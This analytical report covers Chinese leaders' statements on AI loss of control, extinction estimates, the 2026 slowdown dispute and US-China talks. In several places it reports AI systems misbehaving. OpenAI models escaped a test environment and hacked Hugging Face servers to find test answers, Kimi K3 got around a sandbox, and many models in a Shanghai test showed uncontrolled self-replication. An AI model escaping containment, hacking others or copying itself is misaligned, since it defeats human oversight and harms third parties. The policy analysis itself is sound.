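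In a January 2019 speech about bottom-line thinking, Xi also told senior officials to guard against black swans (黑天鹅) and gray rhinos (灰犀牛), two terms borrowed from Western books. A black swan is a rare, unexpected event with enormous effects. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term in 2007, partly to attack the habit of calculating the odds of extreme events from past data. A gray rhino, a term from the policy analyst Michele Wucker, is a large, probable and visible danger that people neglect.

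None of the three terms requires a probability. "Gray rhino" implies that the danger is likely, without specifying how likely, and "black swan" implies that nobody has a reliable figure. A 5% chance of extinction fits neither term well. Researchers have been warning about extinction for years, so it would not come as a surprise, but it is much less likely than a gray rhino is supposed to be. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has used "gray rhino" in connection with AI, which suggests a visible danger that needs attention now. CAICT's low near-term rating for loss of control suggests much less urgency.

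Bottom-line thinking is the most useful of the three for someone who wants precautions against extinction, because an official can follow it without first deciding how likely extinction is. Weng's plan for an AI "Chernobyl" is an example. He thinks existing research treats AI too much like an ordinary social risk and pays little attention to who causes an accident or how it affects the future. His remedies therefore include making algorithms more transparent and preventing harm from passing to later generations. By harm to later generations he means energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of society, so even a writer who starts from the worst case does not necessarily have extinction in mind.

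Bottom-line thinking gives officials no way to decide how much to spend or which worst case to prepare for. An official who fears losing control of AI can use it to justify a pause, while one who fears that China will fall behind the United States can use it to justify building faster. To choose between them, the leadership would have to compare the two dangers, which is hard to do well without some idea of how likely each one is.

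### Rejecting an estimate, ignoring it, or planning without one

CAICT's low rating is compatible with the surveys' 5% estimate of extinction. The rating concerns the near term, while the 5% had no deadline, and many people would call 5% "low" anyway. Rejecting the estimate would mean disputing it, for example by arguing that the true chance is far lower or that the survey was unsound. The academy may agree with the median AI researcher about the odds but disagree about what response they require.

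CAICT included loss of control in its assessment, but Concordia AI found no discussion in the November report of AI helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This surprised Concordia, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those dangers in public. The omission cannot mean that the Chinese state had dismissed the subject, because three days after CAICT's report the State Council's information office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" in a white paper on arms control.

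Planning for the worst case without an estimate is more common among Chinese experts. A World Internet Conference report, also published in November 2025, warns that AI may threaten "even human survival". Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and about 40 experts from China and abroad contributed. They want countries to share tools for testing AI and to warn one another of danger across borders. Emergency protocols would let governments suspend experiments and stop a model from being deployed if a catastrophic risk appeared. The internet regulator organises the conference, so its officials have presumably seen these proposals. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not discuss its safety, which suggests the subject interested the experts more than the politicians.

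Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of one of the model AI laws, would give such a plan legal force. In an essay that Concordia AI summarises, he cites leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He wants Chinese law to include a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. The government could create this power without agreeing on the odds of extinction, and it would cost companies little until the State Council used it.

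Zhou also wants strict criteria for using the power, so that officials cannot abuse it. Test results could supply these criteria. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without instructions when their workload surged or their computing resources were cut. The researchers checked whether each agent decided it needed to act, formed an intention to copy itself, made a working copy and confirmed that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

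If the State Council had Zhou's safety valve, it would have to decide whether a result like this was enough to halt a model. Waiting for an actual escape might be too late, but acting on every worrying test could stop much of the industry. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the tested behaviour was to lead to disaster outside the laboratory, though for a particular model and with evidence to examine. This is hypothetical for now. Zhou acknowledges that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

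## What have China's leaders said about keeping AI under human control?

In November 2024 Xi agreed with the American president that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. By July 2026 he was publicly calling for measures to stop AI from getting out of control. No top leader is on record as having spoken of human extinction from AI, or cited an estimate of its probability, in those twenty months. MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, which runs to October 2026, quotes Zeng Yi on extinction and Andrew Yao on "existential risks". MIRI would presumably have quoted a leader who used either term.

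### Nuclear weapons

When Xi met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said at a White House briefing that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* reported that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting contained a similar statement. Zeng Yi had asked for much the same thing at the Security Council sixteen months earlier.

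The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a president could launch because of an AI system's false alarm without breaking the agreement. The published wording also gives neither side a way to check the other's systems. Still, nuclear war is one of the few ways in which the AI of 2024 could have contributed to killing a large part of humanity. The agreement addresses that danger, which is different from the danger of an AI that resists human orders.

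### Brakes and a gray rhino

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. According to Xinhua (2025), he spoke about AI after his prepared address, in answer to questions from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab.

Ding compared AI to a car on a highway, saying that drivers who have no control over the brakes "can't confidently press the accelerator" (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). He was defending safety on the grounds that it helps development, an argument that an official with no fear of extinction could easily accept.

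Ding used "gray rhino" to warn about a disorderly race between countries, not about AI escaping control. Concordia AI believes nobody at his level had applied the term to international AI competition before, and notes that when officials used it about finance, the government also tended to act. Ding promised that China would not take part in reckless competition. According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), he wanted the UN to lead on rules for AI, as it had on nuclear safety and biosecurity, so that the technology would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's box".

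In Cao's *China Daily* article, the words "of uncontrollable risks" follow "Pandora's box" but are outside the quotation marks. The consulate's version of the sentence doesn't include them, so they are probably Cao's explanation and not Ding's own phrase.

### What the Politburo heard

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where an outside expert lectures and Xi speaks. At a February 2025 session on building a "safer China", Xi grouped AI with natural disasters, industrial accidents and unsafe food, as the Third Plenum had done. On 25 April the Politburo devoted a whole session to AI for the first time since October 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture.

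Xi told the Politburo that AI brings risks and challenges "not seen before", according to Xinhua's official English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). At the same session, he asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to guarantee the "safety, reliability and controllability" of AI.

In the same readout, Xi also wanted China to build AI chips and basic software that are "autonomous" and "controllable". Here *kekong* ("controllable") has its other sense, independence from foreign suppliers, so a count of Chinese leaders' calls for controllable AI will include some demands for Chinese-made chips.

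Most of the readout concerns catching up. Xi spoke of gaps in basic theory and core technology, and of the need to "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge in AI". Three months earlier, Ding had promised that China would stay out of reckless competition. Beijing would probably reply that a country can compete without being reckless, but neither Xi nor Ding explained what would make competition reckless.

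Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the Standing Committee, addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He called for "a global AI governance framework that has broad consensus as soon as possible". Xi had told the Politburo nearly the same thing in April. The conference released an action plan the same day, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Beijing also proposed a new international AI organisation at the conference. Li's call was for coordination among governments, so it adds little on whether humans can control AI.

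### A phrase missing from the summary

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots with AI. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT. Two months earlier, CAICT had said that AGI was unlikely to escape human control in the near term. According to the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks".

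Four months later *Qiushi* printed the speech in full. The issue came out on 1 June, according to *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026), an article by the industry minister, Li Lecheng. In the full Chinese text, Xi named the related risks he wanted officials to prepare for: "technology getting out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data. He was speaking about future technologies in general, so the phrase could also apply to a fusion reactor or an engineered microbe.

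Xinhua shortened the whole speech, so it may have cut the phrase only to save space. But its other summaries may have similar omissions. For example, Xi may also have mentioned loss of control at the AI session in April 2025, and outsiders could not tell from what Xinhua published.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In July 2026 Xi spoke about the dangers of AI twice in ten days. On 8 July he told a national science conference that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was "increasingly evident". On 17 July he opened the World AI Conference with his first keynote in the event's nine-year history. This time the government immediately published the full text in Chinese and English.

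In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked four questions that he said humanity must answer, starting with how to get along with thinking machines, and then made recommendations on openness, risk, the diversity of civilisations and global governance. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, noticed how prominently Xi had placed the risks. Leaders had usually left safety to the end or mentioned it briefly alongside other topics.

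Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. "Secondary" here means derivative, the category in which TC260 puts AI that escapes human control. Xi's phrase therefore covers that risk along with many others.

He then advised all countries to adopt the measures he had given the Politburo in 2025. Monitoring is meant to detect a dangerous change, early warning to alert the authorities, and emergency response to limit the damage. This sequence works if the danger grows slowly enough for people to act on the warning. Xi did not say what level of ability should trigger a warning, or who would have the power to halt a system after one. The scientists at the Venice dialogue had wanted governments to set such levels in advance.

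Xi said these systems should "ensure that AI is always under human control", a demand he had already made in the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Near the end of the speech, he made a new call for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控).

The official English differs from the Chinese in several of the passages on risk, as the bilingual text makes clear.

| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation |
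|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ | "How to get along with thinking machines?" | When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them? |
| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | Strengthen the safety (or security) bottom line |
| 发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security" | Gives equal weight to development and security |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The more promptly measures against loss of control must be improved |

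The translators rendered Xi's "equal weight" as "great emphasis", which made China sound more concerned with safety than Xi did. But they weakened his sentence on loss of control. The Chinese has the form "the faster AI advances, the more promptly...", which means that precautions should keep pace with the technology. Taken literally, this is demanding, because AI was advancing very fast in 2026. Xi also spoke of improving measures, which implies that China already had some. The guidelines on AI agents issued that May would be an example.

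MIRI leaves out a condition in the same sentence when it quotes Xi. He said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it. Officials who want strict testing and officials who think the rules already go too far can both cite that clause.

### Openness, growth and a new organisation

Xi put openness and innovation before risk. He called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and its arrival a "rare, historic opportunity", and encouraged companies to share their models as open source. He said the core industries of China's "smart economy" were worth more than a trillion yuan. He also said AI should be a "fine steed" that runs with "both speed and stability". Three years earlier, Ambassador Zhang Jun had warned the Security Council that AI could become a runaway wild horse.

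Open source is the hardest of these aims to reconcile with constant human control, but Xi did not mention the problem. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took the speech to mean that Beijing was not ready to give up open source despite the growing risks. She expected Beijing to respond with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

Even the passage on risk ends with Xi objecting to American limits on selling technology to China. Right after calling for human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) led with this objection and with Xi's view that no single nation should dominate AI.

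The main practical result was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The signatories reportedly included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Graylin describes WAICO as a body for infrastructure and training, aimed at developing countries.

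Xi's own promises had the same emphasis. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and help 30 countries use an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather. He announced no plan for any other warning system, and made no comparable pledge to test powerful models or to tell other governments when one goes wrong.

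Beijing is not unusual in this. The UN's first global dialogue on governing AI ended in Geneva ten days before the speech. Most non-government groups that sent submissions ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. WAICO offers many governments the capacity-building they had asked for.

### Arcesati's reading

Rebecca Arcesati, who leads technology research at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, also wrote for DigiChina that the Shanghai speech was one of Xi's most significant public interventions on AI. She considers it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. His January remark had covered future technologies as a whole, and outsiders had not seen it until June. The standards committee TC260 had already brought the term "loss of control" into Chinese policy by 2024, but Xi has far more authority than the committee.

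Arcesati doubts, however, that the leadership is worried about alignment, meaning the aims of AI systems themselves. The scenario behind many extinction estimates involves an AI that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. But an AI agent can get out of control without having aims of its own, because a criminal has hijacked it or an engineer gave it too many permissions. Xi's phrase covers all of these cases, and his remedies, from laws to emergency response, would be reasonable against any of them.

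She sees Xi's mention of inherent risks as one hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves. The hint is weak, because "inherent risks" could also cover flaws such as inventing facts. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, is more confident. Writing with Graylin and Triolo, she takes Xi to mean risks "internal" and "external" to AI systems, and thinks these overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. That somewhat overstates the overlap, since derivative risks are mostly effects on society and Xi dealt with malicious use separately.

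Xi also said in the speech that countries must shape the values of AI with "humanity's common values". He was arguing that AI should not erode the cultures of different countries, and the phrase is one of his standard diplomatic slogans, so he seems to have been thinking about whose values a model expresses rather than about alignment. A model could express all the approved values in conversation and still evade its supervisors when given a difficult task.

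People who attended the conference came away with different impressions. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking", and heard a leading safety researcher joke that the comments "could have been written by me". Contacts close to the regulators told Triolo's colleague Alvin Wang Graylin that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. Both accounts could be true, because Triolo was judging the speech and Graylin was describing the officials who would have to carry it out.

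### The essay in *Qiushi*

Arcesati also pointed to an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech. She doesn't name it, but her description fits "Let Technology Always Remain a Tool of Humans", which the journal's website dates to 15 July. The byline, Wen Ping, is a pen name, so readers can't tell whether a scholar or a Party office wrote the essay, but in either case it carries much less authority than Xi's speech.

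Wen worries that people will hand over control willingly. As AI's predictions improve, people may stop judging for themselves and do what the algorithm recommends. Wen writes that the deeper danger comes when AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities in ways that ordinary people can neither understand nor question. They would then go from being "the masters of technology" to being data points in it. Wen draws on Marx, who thought that machines should extend human abilities rather than dominate people, and on Confucius, who said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that he should not be merely useful.

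Wen does not mention extinction or describe machines that rebel or copy themselves. Everything Wen describes could happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want, so solving alignment would not prevent it. Wen therefore proposes political and social remedies, including clear legal limits for developers, ethical review from research through to use, systems whose decisions people can trace and explain, and public education about how algorithms work.

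Even so, Wen comes closer than the leaders do to one part of the extinction surveys. The 2023 survey counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction, and a society whose members no longer make its important decisions has lost much of its power. But Wen believes that laws and education can keep people in charge, and does not consider what would happen if they came too late and the loss became permanent.

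Arcesati concludes that, if the essay is a fair guide, the Party is leaning towards a wide definition of human control that includes people's judgement and power in an age of AI. She notes that Western debates put more emphasis on existential risk from superintelligence. An interview in the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, supports her reading. On 22 July the paper asked Zhu Konglin, an academic, why Xi had begun with the question about thinking machines. Zhu answered that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. He also spoke of people's fear of being replaced and of confusion over who is responsible when humans and machines decide together. He acknowledged that AI systems can now behave in ways that humans can't fully predict, but said that AI is neither good nor evil in itself and that the risk comes from how people and AI interact. That is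 hard to reconcile with Xi's reference to inherent risks, which arise from the system itself.

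## How did Beijing answer the extinction warnings of autumn 2026?

In September 2026 Chinese officials and state newspapers attacked an American plan to slow AI down, mostly because it came with tighter limits on selling chips to China. In their published replies, they neither disputed nor accepted the odds of extinction. Two months later an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival and repeated the complaints about export controls.

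### The warnings in the Chinese press

The alarm began with an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had barred the models from the internet, but they broke out of the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and hacked into its servers. A commentator writing as Zhong Yan described the incident on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, comparing the models to an exam candidate who escapes from the room and searches the teachers' office for the answers.

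On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and other researchers at the company voiced similar fears. Chinese state media reported the warnings without mockery. David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates part of a *Global Times* report that Guangming Online, another state newspaper's website, carried on 10 September. Citing Axios, the report said three Anthropic researchers feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity this decade. It included Axios's caveat that the researchers did not see a high-level threat as imminent.

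The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) took a more alarmed tone the same day. Its article *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) summarised an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI. Guancha added that people might be losing their understanding and control of such systems.

The extinction estimate also reached Chinese readers, but with different deadlines. A commentator writing as Guan Chao on the portal ifeng opened with a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which matches Evan Hubinger's estimate. The science writer Fang Shimin gave about 10%, alongside a deadline at the end of this decade. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is more than 2%.

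Neither writer based an argument on the 10% estimate. Guan Chao declined to argue about whether it was large or small, and worried more that people would merely sign decisions an AI had already shaped. Fang thought anyone who expected extinction had seen too much science fiction, because in his view present AI is not really intelligent. He repeated a joke by Hugging Face's chief executive that hearing AI developers describe the danger is like hearing an air-conditioner salesman talk about global warming. But he considered a major disaster from loss of control increasingly likely, since companies want their models to program their own successors.

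### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow frontier AI development. He predicted that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and block China's remote access to data centres in other countries.

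Combining these demands has a logic. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would lose their lead. Amodei told CBS News the next day that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Chip controls would give American companies more time to be careful without being overtaken. But to Beijing, they mean accepting second place before negotiations start. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power that frontier AI needs.

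### Which ministry said what

Reports differ on which ministry replied. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun. Asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), citing the *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

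The Associated Press also quotes the commerce ministry, but on a different subject. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means using a model's output to train another one. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. Stan, or the *Global Times*, may have presented the ministry's reply about distillation as a response to Amodei's essay, or the ministry may have commented on both. The foreign ministry's remark is safer to rely on because the Associated Press reports who said it, on what day, and in answer to what question.

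It isn't clear what Guo meant by "fearmongering". Many foreign readers took it as a dismissal of the extinction warnings, but Guo may have meant fear of China, because the question was about an essay that also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. In the quoted answer, Guo does not mention extinction, loss of control or any probability.

### The risk and the export controls

The *Global Times* was clearer in an editorial on 13 September, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and saying Amodei's real aim was to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editors also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This argument assumes that loss of control is a real danger, so the editors were using the risk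 against Amodei rather than denying it.

The next day the paper published replies from three researchers. The table shows what each researcher objected to and what each said about the danger.

| Who replied | Objection to Amodei | Position on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* editorial | He wants to contain China | Excluding China makes loss of control more likely |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt governance | None stated |
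| Xiang Ligang, telecoms commentator | He asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead | None reported |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models | Had earlier written about AI's existential risks |
| Liu Shaoshan, robotics researcher | Calling AI decisive for civilisation makes an AI company "strategic infrastructure" | None reported |

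Xiao takes existential risk seriously but still objects to Amodei's plan. Liu's objection is closer to Dong Ting's theory that governments and companies promote whichever definition of AI risk suits them.

The timing also suggests that the export controls caused most of the anger. The *Global Times* reported the researchers' extinction warnings straightforwardly on 10 September, but attacked Amodei within a day of his essay, which combined a similar warning with demands on China. The comparison is imperfect because news reports are normally more neutral than editorials, and Amodei also proposed a slowdown that Beijing might have disliked even without the chip controls.

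Distrust of Anthropic extended beyond state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for the AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expected AI to match him at this work within a year, but thought he had to keep working because other companies would build the same models without him. His nightmare was that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he particularly did not want Anthropic to control it. People who share that fear will want powerful models to be open and cheap, which conflicts with the restrictions that people worried about extinction have reason to support.

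### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on the dangers of AI in a government outlet on 13 September. It appeared one day after Amodei's, but a minister's essay takes time to prepare, so it was probably not a reply. Chen may have timed it for Cybersecurity Week, where TC260 released Framework 3.0 the next day.

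Chen set out six principal risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, reports that the essay does not mention human extinction, and gives the first two risks in order:

1. damage to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare";
2. cyberattacks, which AI could make much better at harvesting sensitive and personal information.

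In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) says the six risks also include a threat to the security of China's political regime. This may be Rao's description of the first risk, because deepfakes and influence operations can be used to turn people against a government. Rao summarises Chen's concerns as political, economic and social stability.

Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious threats to China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. In this part of the essay, he is concerned that an attacker could use a foreign model, a concern that would apply equally to a model that obeyed its operator perfectly.

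He had reason to worry about such attacks. Earlier that month the Californian security company Calif showed how AI tools could help someone carry out a major breach of WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments. Thorbecke notes that such an attack could combine Chen's first two risks, because stolen personal data would make deepfakes and manipulation more effective. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since reduced the weakness.

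As the head of an intelligence agency, Chen would naturally think first about hackers and hostile propaganda. His silence on extinction is therefore better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole leadership's views. But he named six other risks, and he was writing in the week when the extinction warnings were world news.

His main proposal was to speed up the creation of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. The Third Plenum had called for something similar in 2024, in a clause on overseeing AI safety.

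### Whether Chinese models are advanced enough

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another reason the warnings seemed remote in China. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", he said, until they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged the need for balance, according to Thorbecke.

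It is plausible that a researcher who has watched a model break into another company's servers will find loss of control easier to believe in. But speeding up to feel the risk would be a poor way to learn about a danger that might be irreversible. Chinese developers could learn from the American incidents instead, if the American companies shared the details. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese companies trained larger models faster.

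By the time Thorbecke reported Xu's remarks in October, a Chinese model had already shown some of the behaviour Xu considered remote. In August, Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Thorbecke credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American organisation, while The Straits Times says the sandbox belonged to the British AI Security Institute. The escape seems to have been less serious than the OpenAI incident, since neither account mentions a break-in at another company.

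Chinese laboratories are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, the research that Coxon warned about when he resigned. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This would help explain why their leaders can discuss AI self-improvement calmly. Someone who expects self-improvement to stop near human ability will see a productivity tool with some security problems, not the route to extinction that people who expect it to continue may see.

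### The talks in September

The two governments had been preparing to discuss AI since Trump visited China in May. The foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, which would end a two-year break in direct talks on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

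The previous round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The quarrel over Amodei's essay repeated this disagreement in public.

Chinese and American officials planned new talks on the risks of frontier AI for mid-September, ahead of a summit between Xi and Trump on 24 September. Before the talks, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel reported that trust was low on both sides. Washington was unsure what China wanted, and a Chinese state media commentary accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

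At the summit, Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control. The main practical result on AI safety was a new "channel" for the two governments to report AI-related incidents to each other. If a model escaped onto servers in the other country, a quick warning could help engineers find the copies before they spread. Officials could also use the channel to say that an attack came from a malfunctioning AI and not from their government.

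Thorbecke is doubtful about the crisis line for two reasons. It is used only after something has gone wrong, and Beijing has ignored such lines before. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on one. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly, because they understand the technology better than officials do.

The channel suits Beijing's usual emphasis on early warning and emergency response. It requires no agreement about the odds of extinction and does not slow research. It left the dispute over technology controls unresolved, and by late October China had introduced AI export controls of its own. Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), that the new controls did not mean the end of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

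### The article in *Qiushi*

On 16 November *Qiushi* published an article on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The byline, Qing Yuan, gives no title or institution, which suggests a pen name. The article therefore carries less authority than a speech by Xi or an essay under a minister's name, but the journal's editors would not carelessly print a sentence about human survival.

Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that "major safety risks that threaten human survival" may even follow. The claims become less certain as the harm grows.

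Qing Yuan goes further than Xi did in July. At the time, Rebecca Arcesati doubted that the leadership was worried about the aims of AI systems themselves, but Qing Yuan refers to those aims directly. Gao Wen and his co-authors made a similar argument in 2021, but they were scientists writing in an engineering journal, and they thought catastrophe would be the default result of an intelligence explosion.

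Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That seems right. TC260, a standards committee, had added human survival to its list of possible harms in September, but *Qiushi* has far more political standing and reaches officials who would never read a technical framework.

The translation is somewhat uncertain. Qing Yuan's phrase is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), and Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe an eruption or a sudden surge, whereas a literal explosion is usually *baozha* (爆炸). A surge in AI's abilities could simply mean a year of rapid progress. But Qing Yuan says AI may acquire its own goals in the process and threaten human survival, so "intelligence explosion" fits the sentence better.

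### Two earlier articles

Earlier articles on *Qiushi*'s website make the November warning look less sudden. In June the site carried an essay by Yang Jianlei from the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*. Yang treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He described AI as a production tool without consciousness or moral responsibility.

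Zhong Yan took nearly the opposite view in the July commentary on the Hugging Face incident. He explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told only to make paper clips and uses up all of the Earth's resources doing so. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control. He included the view of a sceptic, Yann LeCun, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

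A Party website had printed a probability close to an extinction estimate two months before the September quarrel. Hinton's range usually refers to AI wiping out humanity, but Zhong presented it as the chance of complete loss of control. He used it to show that the danger was real, but did not work out how much precaution a 10% or 20% risk would justify. He wrote that refusing to develop or use AI was certainly not the answer. He criticised the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and Europe for regulating so strictly that it hindered innovation.

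The July commentary and the September replies served similar political purposes. After an American model escaped, Zhong could present the risk as evidence against American policy. The *Global Times* attacked an American executive's motives when he used the risk to argue for chip controls. Neither Zhong nor the newspaper needed to deny that AI could become dangerous.

### What Qing Yuan wants governments to do

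The sentence on survival comes at the end of a paragraph about cross-border dangers. Qing Yuan first discusses deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict. The article then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital investment. It gives no probability of extinction and does not call for slower development.

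Qing Yuan mainly criticizes existing governance for moving too slowly. Countries can spend years negotiating one technical standard while AI changes almost daily. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting mistrust has held back work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

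The remedies are much milder than the warning. Governments should draw safety red lines, though Qing Yuan doesn't say where, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The article repeats Xi's July proposals for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Because the great powers don't trust one another, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects:

- weather and climate warnings;
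- public health monitoring;
- disaster relief;
- AI services that improve people's daily lives.

Cooperation on floods or epidemics might build enough trust for harder negotiations later. But it would not directly address an AI that had developed its own goals, and the trust could come too late. Qing Yuan's complaint that diplomacy takes years while AI advances daily also applies to this plan. If the signs of AI escaping human constraints are already visible, joint risk assessment would be a more useful first step.

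### Doubts about a change of policy

Thibodeau points out that readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The article supports this reading, since it doesn't call for a slowdown and most of it could have appeared in *Qiushi* a year earlier.

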